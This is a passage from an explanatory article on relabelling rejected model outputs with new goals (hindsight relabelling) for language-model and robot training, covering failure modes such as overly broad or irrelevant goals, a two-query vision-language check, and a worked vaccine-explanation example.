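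Some models also ignored the context. The researchers asked for bad responses to be rated highly, which should have reversed most of the models' choices. On Chatbot Arena, the original Mistral reward model still agreed with the human preferences 65% of the time, and the version trained on reversals agreed 52% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 39%. A satisfaction check with this fault might give B the same verdict whether the request mentioned a ten-year-old or a biology student.

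Several choices by one user are better evidence of the context than a single choice. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the test items as five imaginary users would, then infer each user's profile from some of that user's choices. The reversal-trained model's average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. This method can't improve a persona invented for a rejected output, because the imagined user has made no other choices.

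A reversed preference doesn't provide a goal label either. Each of the two published outputs for the pineapple prompt is preferred under a different criterion, but both fail the request because they have one paragraph instead of five.

### Relabelling that goes wrong

A new goal can be true of an output but too broad to be useful for training. For example, "Explain what vaccines do" fits B, but it also fits A and almost any other reply to the prompt, so the policy learns nothing about how B differs from them. A satisfaction check that accepts every goal is worse, because it also produces many false labels.

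The relabelling function may also assign the same goal to very different outputs. Denamganaï and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that has to pick up coloured objects. If every failed attempt is given the new instruction "pick up the grey box", the agent practises only that instruction. They warn that using just three of the possible instructions would be nearly as harmful. One of their measures of variety is the probability that two randomly chosen states receive different goals. This probability is 0 for a single goal and 0.67 for three equally common ones, so it can be fairly high even when there are few goals.

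This could easily happen with text. In the BeaverTails personas, words such as "to-the-point" and "concise" appeared almost exclusively with rejected outputs. If a relabelling model gave 90% of rejected outputs the goal "be concise" and the rest the goal "use technical terms", the probability that two randomly chosen ones had different goals would be only 0.18.

Another risk is choosing a goal that B satisfies but few people would ask for, such as "Use the terms antigen, antibody titre and memory cell". Denamganaï and colleagues tested irrelevant goals like this. Their simulated agent succeeded in 58.0% of attempts without relabelling, and in 74.4% when a perfect relabelling function named the object the agent had picked up. It succeeded in 61.7% when the function also described the surroundings in states where the agent hadn't picked anything up, such as a wall in front and a blue box on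 the right. The standard errors are 4 to 7 points, so this is weak evidence that irrelevant goals reduce the benefit of relabelling.

Finally, the output may be bad. If B were both incomprehensible and wrong, a language model asked to describe a user B suits would probably still invent one. B would satisfy the goal "Write a confusing and inaccurate explanation", but a developer usually wouldn't want the policy to get better at that. The relabelling function needs to be able to return no goal for such outputs.

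### A second query that may answer "unsure"

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with safeguards against several of these problems for robots that follow written instructions. When most attempts at a task fail, the method picks one failure and shows a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the model judges that the robot did something meaningful, it writes an instruction that the attempt fulfilled. For example, if a robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put some tape in it instead, the model could write an instruction to put the tape in the bowl.

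In a second query, the model then judges whether this attempt and the others from the same group satisfied the new instruction. It gives each attempt 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 if it is unsure. An attempt can therefore be denied the reward if the model misdescribed the video in the first query.

Checking the whole group also protects against goals that are too broad. The learning algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts fulfil the new instruction, those two score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight fulfil it, every attempt scores 0, so the instruction has no effect on what the robot learns.

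In simulation, the method matched the final performance of ordinary GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical robot arm, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. Removing any of the safeguards, including the options to report that an attempt accomplished nothing or to answer "unsure", reduced the gains in one set of simulated tasks.

The same vision-language model answered both queries, so it could make the same mistake twice. For text, a developer could reduce this risk by having a different model or a person answer the second query.

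Relabelled attempts also need a correction, because the robot chose its actions while following the old instruction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. In these experiments, the median product was about 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, which would have removed almost all of the learning signal. Xu and colleagues instead use each step's own ratio, which had a median of 0.94, and accept a small bias. Hindsight Instruction Replay does the same for each token of a response. Reply B would need a similar correction in reinforcement learning, since the model wrote it for a child.

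### A new request for reply B

A developer could start by showing a language model the original prompt and reply B, then asking for a request that B would fulfil, allowing "none" as an answer. The model shouldn't see reply A, because it might then describe how B differs from A instead of what B achieves. Afterwards, the developer can use A to test whether the proposed goal distinguishes between the two replies.

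| Proposed goal | Does B achieve it? | Does A achieve it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what vaccines do | Yes | Yes, apart from its false claim | Reject as too broad |
| Use the terms antigen, antibody titre and memory cell | Yes | No | Reject because few people would ask for this |
| Explain vaccines to someone who wants more detail than A gives | Yes | No | Reject because it only restates the comparison |
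| Explain to a first-year biology student why vaccine protection varies | Probably | No | Send to a second check |

The second check should receive only the new request and B. It has to establish that B's facts are correct, that a first-year student would understand the terms, and that B explains why protection varies instead of merely stating that it does. If the answer is "unsure", the developer can leave B out and lose one training example. Wrongly accepting B would teach the policy to give students inadequate explanations.

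This process makes almost no use of the rater's preference for A, since the developer could relabel B in the same way without knowing that it had lost. The new label is correct only if B works for a biology student, which the original rater never considered. A biology lecturer could judge that by reading B alone, and might decide that it is too vague for first-year students as well.
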